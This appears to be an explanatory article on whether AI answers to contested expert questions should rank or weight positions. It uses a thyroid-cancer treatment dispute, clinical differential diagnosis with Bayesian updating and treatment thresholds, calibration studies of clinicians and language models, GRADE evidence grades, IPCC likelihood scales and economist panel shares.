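# Weighted or unranked: how AI answers should present competing expert positions

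## What is the choice between a weighted and a flat answer?

People ask AI systems many questions on which qualified experts disagree, such as how to treat a disease or what effects a tax will have. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text in reply to a question, can pick one answer or give a pluralistic answer, which sets out several defensible positions. A position here is any diagnosis, recommendation or view that at least some qualified experts defend.

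The designer of a pluralistic answer has to decide whether to mark the positions as unequal. A flat answer lists them without any rank, number or grade, while a weighted answer ranks them or states a weight for each. The two can contain the same positions and still give the reader different information. Medicine has long used a weighted format, the differential, which is a clinician's list, usually ordered, of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings.

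### One patient, three treatments

In *Active surveillance for low-risk papillary thyroid microcarcinoma*, Effraimidis, Sazakli and colleagues (2025) asked Greek endocrinologists about a 60-year-old woman with a papillary thyroid cancer 7 mm across. The tumour was wholly inside the thyroid, the hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck. Ultrasound showed no suspicious lymph nodes, and she had no other illness. The death rate from cancers of this type and size is below 0.1%, according to *Treatment hotspots and controversies in papillary thyroid microcarcinoma* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

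Specialists defend three main ways of managing it. Under active surveillance, doctors leave the tumour in place, check it regularly by ultrasound and operate if it grows or spreads. In a lobectomy, a surgeon removes the half of the gland that contains the tumour. In a total thyroidectomy, the surgeon removes the whole gland, and the patient takes replacement hormone for life. A less common option, thermal ablation, destroys the tumour with heat. Of the 201 endocrinologists who replied to the Greek survey, 46.8% chose total thyroidectomy, 31.3% surveillance, 20.9% lobectomy and 1.0% ablation.

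The case for surveillance rests largely on long follow-up. Yu and colleagues cite a Japanese hospital that watched 1,235 low-risk patients. None died of the cancer, and 8.5% had tumours that grew by 3 mm or more. Lobectomy removes the tumour and lets a pathologist examine it, and it carries less risk than removing the whole thyroid. Total thyroidectomy injured the nerve that controls the voice in 4.2% of patients, compared with 2.0% for lobectomy, according to figures that Yu and colleagues quote.

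Total removal also has defenders. In *Total Thyroidectomy vs. Lobectomy in Papillary Thyroid Microcarcinoma* (2025), Battistella, Pomba and colleagues, surgeons in Padua, favour it for selected patients. Their reasons are that cancer can turn up in the other half of the gland, as it did in 17.7% of their 130 cases, and that a second operation through scar tissue is riskier than the first. They also concede that 12 of those patients had more surgery than they needed.

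American guidelines tend to favour alternatives to the most popular Greek choice. In *2025 American Thyroid Association Management Guidelines for Adult Patients*, Ringel, Sosa and colleagues (2025) advise that doctors may offer surveillance to some patients with tumours of up to 1 cm. They recommend that surgeons operating on a low-risk tumour of up to 2 cm start with a lobectomy unless there is a reason to remove the other half of the thyroid. The Greek survey closed before those guidelines appeared, but Effraimidis and colleagues note that earlier guidelines had accepted lobectomy for such patients for over a decade.

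### The answer in three formats

Suppose the woman asks a language model what specialists would advise. As a flat list, in alphabetical order, the answer might run:

- Active surveillance: regular ultrasound, with surgery if the tumour grows or spreads.
- Lobectomy: removal of the half of the thyroid that contains the tumour.
- Total thyroidectomy: removal of the whole thyroid.

Even a flat answer has to list one position first. *Implementing active surveillance for low-risk thyroid carcinoma into clinical practice*, a set of recommendations for Latin America, warns doctors that patients usually favour the first option they hear. If an answer states that its order is alphabetical, readers can tell that it isn't a ranking, though they may still favour the first position.

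A ranked list turns the order into a judgement. This ranking is invented:

1. Lobectomy
2. Active surveillance
3. Total thyroidectomy

The reader now learns which position comes out ahead but not by how much. A near tie and a runaway lead produce the same list. Stated weights supply the distances, and all of these figures are invented:

- Lobectomy: 0.50
- Active surveillance: 0.35
- Total thyroidectomy: 0.10
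- Some option not listed here, such as thermal ablation: 0.05

These numbers are credences. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a position is correct. The number is meaningful only if "correct" is defined, and here it means that the treatment would leave this patient in the best health ten years from now.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a doctor gives each of 100 thyroid nodules a 0.2 probability of being cancerous, and about 20 of them are, the doctor is well calibrated at that level. A single nodule can't show whether the doctor is well calibrated, since a 0.2 probability is compatible with either result.

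The weight beside a treatment can be a credence, a grade of evidence or a practitioner share. Ringel and colleagues grade the evidence, rating the certainty behind their advice as low for surveillance and moderate for lobectomy. The Greek percentages are practitioner shares, the fraction of a defined group of experts who hold each position. Because total thyroidectomy ranks first by practitioner share in Greece but last of the three treatments in the invented credences, a weighted answer is hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of weight.

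### Overton and distributional pluralism

Much of the vocabulary for pluralistic answers comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes how to build AI systems that serve people with differing values. *Position* distinguishes several meanings of "pluralistic", two of which are directly relevant to weights.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A question's Overton window is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains all of them.

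A set has no order and no numbers attached to its members, so the flat, ranked and weighted thyroid answers, which name the same three treatments, are equally Overton-pluralistic. The strength of support matters only in deciding which answers to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a designer could poll people and require a minimum level of support for each answer. A 5% threshold among the Greek endocrinologists would exclude ablation and include lobectomy, at 20.9%, and total thyroidectomy, at 46.8%, on the same terms. The word "reasonable" also combines two tests, popularity and evidence, and an answer can pass one but fail the other. Total thyroidectomy easily passes the popularity test in Greece, whatever a reader makes of the evidence for it in a patient like this one.

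Sorensen and colleagues warned that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, making unequally supported positions look equally supported. They suggested stating the support or certainty for each answer, which they said language models of the time struggled to do. Even in a well-drawn window, two positions can both deserve a place and still differ greatly in support, and the definition of Overton pluralism does not require an answer to show that difference.

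Distributional pluralism does involve proportions. A model has this property if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and g is the reference group. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give that answer.

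If a distributionally pluralistic model reflected the views of the Greek endocrinologists and were asked the question 1,000 times, it would recommend total thyroidectomy about 468 times, surveillance 313 times, lobectomy 209 times and ablation 10 times. These proportions appear only across all the replies, so the woman who asks once may get a single recommendation and no sign that other positions exist. To turn distributional pluralism into a weighted answer, a designer has to make the model state the shares within a single reply.

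Sorensen and colleagues describe a distributionally pluralistic model as well calibrated to its population. Calibration in the nodule example was different because it was tested against how many nodules proved to be cancer. A model could reproduce exactly the share of endocrinologists who hold each view and still predict patients' outcomes poorly.

The shares also depend on which clinicians are surveyed and which case they are asked about. Widjaja, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Current patterns of care in low-risk thyroid cancer*, asked Australian clinicians about a 40-year-old woman with a 15 mm tumour. Among those who answered, 69% chose lobectomy, 26% total thyroidectomy and 2.5% surveillance. These results can't be compared directly with those from Greece, because the tumour was larger and the patient younger, but a model that relied on the wrong survey would give this patient the wrong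 proportions.

### Coverage and validity

Researchers need some way to score a pluralistic answer. Wu and Bodhwani offer two simple ratios for the Overton kind. Let H be the set of positions that the relevant people support or regard as defensible, and M the set of positions in the model's answer. Then

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, and M ∩ H contains the positions that appear in both sets. Coverage is the fraction of the defensible positions that the answer includes. Validity is the fraction of the answer's positions that are defensible. Without validity, a model could raise its score by listing as many positions as possible.

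For the thyroid patient, let H contain four positions: surveillance, lobectomy, total thyroidectomy and ablation, which Ringel and colleagues also allow for selected patients. The flat list names three of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, and its validity is 3/3, or 1. The ranked list names the same three and gets the same scores. So does the list with credences, if its last line counts as a reserve and not as a fourth position. Swapping the invented weights, so that total thyroidectomy gets 0.50 and lobectomy 0.10, changes neither score.

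The ratios do change when an option is added or removed. Suppose the model added chemotherapy, which Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, an American Thyroid Association publication for lay readers, mentions only for some advanced cancers. Validity would drop to 3/4. A designer can therefore use the ratios to detect a bad addition or an omission, but not to decide whether to add weights or to judge whether the weights are any good.

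Some researchers therefore measure breadth and proportion separately. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews written by models with reviews written by people. One score counts the clusters of human content that appear at least once in the models' reviews, so a topic that appears in half the human reviews counts the same as one that few people raise. Another measures how far the models' distribution lies from the human one, with 0 for a perfect match. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 to write as a range of different people, it covered 98.0% of the topic clusters, with a distance of 0.11.

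A close match on proportions can also hide an omission. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group whose members choose three answers in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The model misplaces only a tenth of the total weight, but it omits the answer that one in ten members chose.

Some Overton benchmarks are more sensitive to weight than the two ratios. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test of 60 questions in which a judge model estimates, from 1 to 5, how well a response would represent each of many real users. A user whose opinion appears with a weight of 0.02 might feel less well represented than if it appeared in a flat list. If the judge's estimates reflect this, adding accurate weights could lower the score.

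### Three kinds of disagreement

Whether a credence makes sense depends on what the experts disagree about. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, whose doctor suspects either appendicitis or a kidney stone. One diagnosis is true, but the doctor does not yet know which. The doctor might order a blood count and a urine test to find out, and both tests are appropriate.

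Puri and colleagues train models to list several answers with a confidence for each. When only one answer can be right, the confidences can sum to at most one, because more confidence in appendicitis leaves less for a kidney stone. When several answers can be right together, each confidence is set separately and the total can exceed one. For example, a doctor can be 0.9 sure that a blood count is appropriate and 0.9 sure that a urine test is too.

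Some questions in the thyroid dispute have one true but unknown answer, such as whether there is cancer in the other half of this woman's gland, or whether lobectomy shortens lives. On the second question, Ullmann and Sosa (2025), in *The Landmark Series*, describe two large studies of the same American cancer database that came to opposite conclusions. The 2007 study, of more than 52,000 patients, found worse survival after lobectomy for tumours over 1 cm. The 2014 study, of almost 62,000 patients treated later, could adjust for more features of the tumour, such as growth beyond the gland, and found no difference for tumours of 1 to 4 cm. That should make equal survival seem more likely to a reader. For a 7 mm tumour the dispute hardly arises, since even the 2007 study found no difference below 1 cm.

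Other parts of the dispute allow several acceptable answers. Surveillance and lobectomy can both be sound offers to this patient, and many Japanese specialists seem to agree. In the survey *Active Surveillance Versus Immediate Surgery*, 38.8% of institutions presented both options and left the choice to the patient, while 31.3% recommended surveillance first and 26.1% recommended surgery. If the question is which treatments are acceptable, credences of 0.50 and 0.35 are badly misleading, because both numbers might belong above 0.9.

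Other disputes are about values. Two doctors could agree on every probability and still advise differently, because one cares more about sparing the patient an operation and the other about ridding her of a known cancer. Patients differ in the same way. *Risk of Cancer Recurrence Exerts the Strongest Influence on Choice* (Hampton, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that the risk of the cancer coming back counted most in the choice between surveillance and surgery. Somebody who dreads surgery may reasonably give that risk less weight, and no follow-up study could show that they were wrong to do so.

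It can be hard for an outsider to tell which kind of disagreement experts are having. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes a rule of thumb for groups of AI agents that judge the same case, which is that agents who reason similarly but reach different conclusions probably weigh values differently. This is a sensible first guess, but agents whose reasoning is similar can still make different assumptions about the facts. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a system that sorts disagreements more finely, separating conflicts of values and priorities from differences in definitions and underlying assumptions. Some of those assumptions are empirical, so an apparent conflict of values may depend partly on a question that evidence could answer.

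The invented credences for the thyroid patient mix all this together. They were probabilities that a treatment would leave her in the best health after ten years. Estimating them takes more than facts, because someone has to decide whether a woman with a hoarse voice and no tumour is healthier than a woman with a clear voice and a 7 mm cancer that has not grown. The patient may not rank those outcomes as her doctor does.

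## How does a clinical differential weight its entries?

The invented thyroid credences mixed facts with values. Clinicians who draw up a differential try to keep the two apart. They estimate how probable each condition is separately from how much harm it could do and how well treatment would work.

### From findings to probabilities

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed American clinicians about several imaginary patients. One is a 35-year-old smoker who was healthy until five days ago and now has fatigue, worsening breathlessness and a cough that brings up phlegm. She has a temperature of 38.9°C and faint breath sounds low on the right side of her chest.

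The doctor lists conditions that could explain these findings. Pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue, is an obvious candidate. Others are acute bronchitis, an infection of the airways, and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung.

Each candidate then needs a starting probability, which doctors call the pretest probability. Ideally it comes from a base rate, the share of patients with similar findings who have the condition. Morgan and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and put this woman's probability of pneumonia at 25% to 42%.

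A test result changes that figure. How much depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often people with the disease get that result divided by how often people without the disease get it. For a chest X-ray and pneumonia, Morgan and colleagues took the ratio to be 2.57 for a positive result and 0.33 for a negative one. An X-ray would have these ratios if it was positive in 77 of every 100 patients with pneumonia and 30 of every 100 without it. The positive ratio would be 77/30, or about 2.57, and the negative ratio would be 23/70, or about 0.33, because the other 23 and 70 patients would test negative.

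The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the woman's starting probability is one third, which is inside the range. Her odds are 0.5. A positive X-ray multiplies them by 2.57 to give 1.285, which converts to a probability of 1.285/2.285, or 56%. A negative X-ray multiplies them by 0.33 to give 0.165, and the probability falls to 14%. Neither result would therefore confirm or rule out pneumonia in her case.

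To revise the list, the doctor multiplies each condition's starting probability by the chance that the condition would produce the test result, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities sum to one again. In the table below, all the starting figures except pneumonia's are invented. For simplicity, an X-ray is also assumed to be positive in 30 of every 100 patients with any of the other conditions.

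| Condition | Before the X-ray | After a positive X-ray | After a negative X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute bronchitis | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Pneumonia | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Something not listed | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A negative X-ray makes bronchitis more probable even though nobody tested for bronchitis, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and pneumonia's has fallen. The last row holds the residual weight, which is the probability of answers that are not on the list. Without it, the probabilities of the three named conditions would have to add up to 100%, and all three would look more likely than they are. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test of AI models on examination questions and patient cases, suggests a similar safeguard of including an explicit "other" answer and checking how the models use it.

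### Other ways to order the list

Doctors have good reasons to order a differential by something other than probability. Richardson and colleagues describe three kinds of list in their guides to disease probability in differential diagnosis. A probabilistic list starts with the most likely condition, a prognostic list starts with the condition that would do the most harm if missed, and a pragmatic list starts with the one that responds best to treatment.

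For the woman with the cough, each rule could put a different condition at the top. Acute bronchitis leads the probabilistic list before the X-ray. Pulmonary embolism leads the prognostic list because a large clot can kill within hours. Pneumonia arguably leads the pragmatic list, since antibiotics cure most bacterial cases, while bronchitis usually clears up without treatment. A reader who didn't know that the prognostic list was ordered by danger could easily see pulmonary embolism at the top and conclude that she probably had a clot.

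Researchers assessing a differential also need to measure separately how well it covers dangerous diagnoses. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview on teaching cases. For 18 of these cases, they measured the proportion of "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model named from only the information available at a patient's first assessment. Its median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figure for doctors. On the same set of teaching cases, the model got full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. The comparison on dangerous conditions could miss a real difference because it used only 18 cases, but the results show that good marks for reasoning don't guarantee an advantage in spotting those conditions.

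### Thresholds for testing and treating

A condition with a probability of 0.03 can be worth testing for, while one with a probability of 0.43 may need only rest. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) explained how to make such decisions by combining the probability of a disease with the benefits and risks of treating it and the reliability and risks of the test.

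The simplest version has no test. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold:

Treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If benefit and harm are the same size, the threshold is 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that antibiotics help a patient with pneumonia four times as much as they harm a patient without it. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The woman's doctor should give antibiotics after a positive X-ray, when the probability of pneumonia is 56%, and withhold them after a negative one, when it is 14%.

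Adding a test produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and should test only between the two. If the X-ray in the antibiotic example were free and harmless, the thresholds would be about 9% and 43%. A positive result would be just enough to raise a 9% probability to 20%, and a negative result just enough to lower a 43% probability to 20%. Any cost or risk in the test narrows the range where testing is worthwhile from both ends.

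People can also differ in their thresholds without differing in how well they judge risk. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares how well a language model and intensive care specialists predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after an aneurysm had burst. Among patients who developed this complication, the model had labelled fewer as low risk than the specialists had. But it was no better at distinguishing them from patients who did not develop it. The model used the "low risk" label less often for both groups, and so raised more false alarms.

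Patients' values affect the threshold too. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, include them in a more detailed formula:

Treatment threshold = (V × H) / (R × M)

In this version, H is the risk of serious harm from treatment, M is the risk of serious harm from the untreated disease, and R is the fraction of that harm that treatment prevents. V is how bad the patient considers the harm of treatment, relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose H is 2%, M is 25% and R is 0.8. For a patient who thinks the two harms are equally bad, V is 1 and the threshold is 10%. For a patient who thinks the harm of treatment is twice as bad, V is 2 and the threshold is 20%. If both patients have a 15% probability of disease and agree on all the facts, the first should still accept treatment and the second should refuse it.

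According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones they act on.

### How good clinicians' probabilities are

The thresholds are of little use if the probabilities are wrong. To test how well clinicians estimate these probabilities, Morgan and colleagues offered a survey to 723 primary care clinicians in seven US states and Washington, DC, between 2018 and 2019. The 553 who answered every question included 290 doctors still in specialist training, 202 fully trained doctors, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They estimated the probability of a disease in each of four imaginary patients before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of doctors worked out the reference answers from published studies.

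Researchers later gave the same cases to language models, running each case 100 times. The table shows the reference ranges and the median estimates as percentages. The models' figures come from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of the 2026 study.

| Disease and stage | Reference range | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
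| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| After positive X-ray | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 94.9 |
| After negative X-ray | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| After positive mammogram | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| After negative mammogram | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), before stress test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
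| After positive stress test | 2–11 | 70 | 68.7 | 10.9 |
| After negative stress test | 0.4–2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Urinary infection, before urine culture | 0–1 | 20 | 25.6 | 15 |
| After positive culture | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| After negative culture | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The clinicians' median estimate was too high in all twelve rows. For pneumonia, most of the error came from overestimating the probability before the test. A starting probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should rise to 91% after a positive X-ray and fall to 57% after a negative one. The clinicians' medians were close to these, at 95% and 50%, so they had roughly the right idea of what an X-ray can show.

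They also updated badly on other tests. Morgan and colleagues divided each person's odds after the test by their odds before it to get the likelihood ratio the person had in effect used. For a positive stress test the median was 21, while the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram the median was 1, as if a negative result carried no information.

Another question described a made-up disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. The median clinician thought a person who tested positive had a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would correctly flag one and wrongly flag about 50.

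These errors could affect treatment. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the clinicians would still have given antibiotics to the woman with the cough. A doctor who believed she had a 50% chance of pneumonia would be right to do so under the illustrative 20% threshold, but the evidence puts her probability at 10% to 19%. Some clinicians may have had a lower threshold for treating. That explanation is less convincing for the heart patient. After a positive test, she had at most an 11% chance of ischaemia, yet 78.1% would have treated her for it.

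Many clinicians may not think in probabilities. One told researchers that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine". *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* describes most diagnostic reasoning in that setting as intuitive, with experienced doctors often recognising a pattern before they analyse it. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, notes that medical students may learn about test accuracy but lack training that combines probability with clinical work.

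The survey is a limited test of differentials. Half the participants were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients are often sicker than average. They also had no reference materials. More importantly, they judged one disease at a time. A doctor who overestimates every condition on a list may still rank them correctly, so these results cast more doubt on a differential's probabilities than on its ranking.

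### Models on the same cases

Language models have done better on these cases, though unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 had smaller average errors than the clinicians before testing and after negative results. After positive results, it was more accurate in two of the five cases, about equal in two and worse in one. Its average errors were smaller partly because its answers varied less, while some clinicians made very large errors.

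Brodeur and colleagues found o1-preview modestly better than GPT-4 overall. Its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in eleven of the twelve rows. The gain was largest for the positive stress test, where its average error was 5.7 percentage points and the clinicians' was 56.3. But its median estimate fell inside the reference range in only three rows and was far too high in every pneumonia row, so a patient who relied on it would have received a number that was better than a typical clinician's but still misleading.

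*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports results for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 52 cases of joint and immune disease. The model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90 in only 44% of the cases, and all of those answers were correct. According to the study, good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, even within a single specialty.

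### Where the analogy with expert positions fails

The weights in most differentials are meaningful because there is one true state of affairs, the answer can be checked later, base rates are available, and each entry is tied to an action. A dispute between schools of practice, such as the one between the surgeons and the advocates of surveillance in the thyroid case, can lack all four.

The woman with the cough either has pneumonia or doesn't, regardless of her preferences. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) contrast diagnosis with management, which covers treatment, further tests and follow-up. They argue that a diagnosis is usually correct or incorrect, while several ways of managing a patient can be reasonable. A patient's preferences should not influence the diagnosis, but they nearly always matter in choosing how to manage it. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*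 makes the same distinction and adds that patients often take an active part in choosing a treatment.

Even diagnosis can involve disputes about definitions. The urinary case in the survey was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. Doctors no longer count bacteria without symptoms as an infection, which is why the reference probability was so low. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' high estimates partly reflect this change in definition. If so, some clinicians disagreed with the panel about what counts as an infection, and better knowledge of base rates would not have resolved that disagreement.

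Measuring calibration requires a later check. When Brodeur and colleagues compared differentials for real emergency patients, two doctors first read each patient's full medical record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. Nobody can check the thyroid patient's treatment this way. If she has a lobectomy and stays well, her record won't show how she would have done under surveillance. Researchers can compare groups of patients instead, but their results can conflict, as the two studies of lobectomy and survival did.

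Base rates are missing for a similar reason. Researchers can count cases to find out how often a cough like this woman's means pneumonia. But to find out how often lobectomy is the best choice for patients like the one with the thyroid tumour, they would first need to know which choice was best for each patient. The share of Greek endocrinologists who chose total thyroidectomy measures how popular the operation is among them, not how often it is best for such patients, so a practitioner share like this would not work as a pretest probability.

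Each condition in a differential points to an action but is separate from it, so a doctor can test for an embolism with a 3% probability while leaving a more likely bronchitis alone. In the thyroid list, the entries are themselves actions, and a credence that one of them is best already includes a judgement of its benefits and harms. Using that credence as the probability in the threshold formula would count those benefits and harms twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a related error in decisions about preventing another blood clot. The standard formula counts a new clot twice if it is both the disease whose probability the doctor estimates and the harm that treatment prevents. They derive a different threshold for such cases.

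The format therefore suits the factual questions inside a dispute better than the dispute as a whole. An answer to the thyroid patient could give probabilities for events that doctors can count, such as tumour growth under surveillance or cancer in the other half of the gland. It could then set out the three treatments as options and explain which facts and preferences favour each.

Listing the most dangerous possibility first can also be useful outside diagnosis. If a minority of specialists warn of a rare but serious harm, an answer can put their warning first because ignoring it could be dangerous, as long as the answer also states how likely the harm is.

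## What can the weight beside an expert position mean?

The weights in a clinician's differential diagnosis are estimates of how likely each diagnosis is, and someone can later check which diagnosis was right. In a wider dispute among experts, an AI system may have no such estimates and may use another kind of weight, such as a guideline panel's grade for the evidence or the result of a survey.

### Credences

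A credence always belongs to a person or group, such as a doctor, a forecaster or a panel. They may calculate it from base rates and test results, as in the pneumonia case, or estimate it by judgment. A panel can also ask several experts for their probabilities and combine them.

The simplest way to combine experts' probabilities is to average them, but this can discard much of what the experts know. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, imagines two economists, Laura, who specialises in the labour market, and Ray, who specialises in real estate. They agree on the probability that an economic change will have only a limited effect on both sectors, but for conflicting reasons. To use invented numbers, Laura might put the chance of a limited effect at 0.9 for the labour market and 0.2 for real estate, while Ray puts them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the two effects are independent,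 both economists put the chance of a limited effect on both sectors at 0.18, so any average of their answers is also 0.18. But someone who trusted each economist only in their own field would multiply 0.9 by 0.9 and get 0.81.

Experts' probabilities are still better to average than their best guesses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* examines expert judgements collected over decades in several fields. When experts give single best estimates of a quantity, extreme errors are common enough that adding experts makes the combined forecast worse, but larger and more diverse panels do better when they give probabilities.

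A credence doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts often give their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is little empirical evidence. A guess of 0.1 looks the same as a 0.1 that a doctor bases on thousands of patient records. A reader can infer from either number how the person who gave it would bet, but not how easily new evidence would change that person's mind.

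### Evidence grades

An evidence grade rates the research behind a claim. Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers look at all the relevant studies together and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

The starting grade depends on the type of study. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a guide to a streamlined version of the system, randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high certainty. Studies that compare patients without randomising them start at low. Reviewers can lower the grade if many of the results come from studies with a high risk of bias, or if the evidence comes from a different type of patient. They also grow suspicious if the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, since companies may not have published disappointing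 results. A large effect can raise the grade of well-conducted studies that were not randomised.

The grade applies to a specific claim about the size of an effect. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, quote the GRADE working group's 2017 definition of the grade as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. Suppose trials suggest that a drug prevents 15 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 5 to 25. Reviewers could be highly certain that the drug prevents some deaths, but less certain that it prevents more than 10 per 1,000. The two claims would then get different grades, even though they rest on the same trials.

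This definition makes a grade sound like a credence expressed in words. But the position in a pluralistic answer is often a recommendation, and high-certainty evidence about a treatment can show that it achieves almost nothing. If an answer put "high" beside the treatment's name and left out the finding, readers would probably take the grade as praise for the treatment.

Guideline panels connect grades to recommendations. HIFA's *BMJ*, a health forum's digest of the GRADE papers, explains that high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one. A reader can infer from a low grade that better studies could easily change the advice, but not that the advice is improbable. A treatment that nobody has studied well may still be the best one available.

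### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates the probability of a finding separately from the strength of its support. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each.

The first scale is confidence. A team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, so the authors have to explain their judgement in the text. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the two ratings without a confidence level.

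The second scale is likelihood, which attaches a fixed range of probability to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. They let authors give a likelihood without a confidence level only if confidence is high or very high. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

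Two coins illustrate the reason for that last rule. A gambler has tossed the first thousands of times and found it fair. The second is bent, and nobody has ever tossed it. The gambler's credence in heads might be 0.5 for both. If each coin then landed heads in eight of ten tosses, the credence for the first would barely move. For the bent coin it would rise to 0.75, if the gambler had started out thinking every degree of bias equally likely. "About as likely as not" is a fair description of the first coin, but for the second it would hide that nobody knew anything about it.

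The IPCC's confidence scale reflects agreement as well as evidence. Suppose an AI answer gave an IPCC confidence level and then the share of climate scientists who accept the finding. A reader who treated these as two separate reasons to believe the finding could be counting the same agreement twice.

### Practitioner shares

A practitioner share comes from counting how many experts hold each position. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* is part of a long-running project, formerly known as the IGM panel, that polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe. Panellists say how far they agree with a statement and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In one poll, the Clark Center asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years.

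The Clark Center publishes each result twice, with different denominators. The raw percentages are shares of the whole panel, including members who didn't answer, according to its *Methodology*. The weighted version leaves those members out and weights each remaining reply by the panellist's confidence.

In a hypothetical panel of ten, five members agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 4. Three disagree, each with a confidence of 8, and two don't answer. The raw result is 50% agreement and 30% disagreement. Weighted by confidence, agreement has 20 of the 44 points, or 45%, and disagreement has 24, or 55%. An AI answer could truthfully report either side as ahead, depending on which result it used.

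The rating measures how confident the economist feels about the topic, and a 10 does not mean a probability of 1. Weighting answers by confidence therefore doesn't turn a share into a credence. The ratings also don't show whether people who feel confident are right more often.

The share also depends on the wording of the statement. Since September 2022 the centre has used "measurable" for an effect whose direction is clear and "substantial" for one large enough to matter. An economist who expects AI to raise unemployment slightly could accept a statement with "measurable" and reject the same statement with "substantial". If a language model left the adjective out of its summary, the percentage beside it would no longer be accurate.

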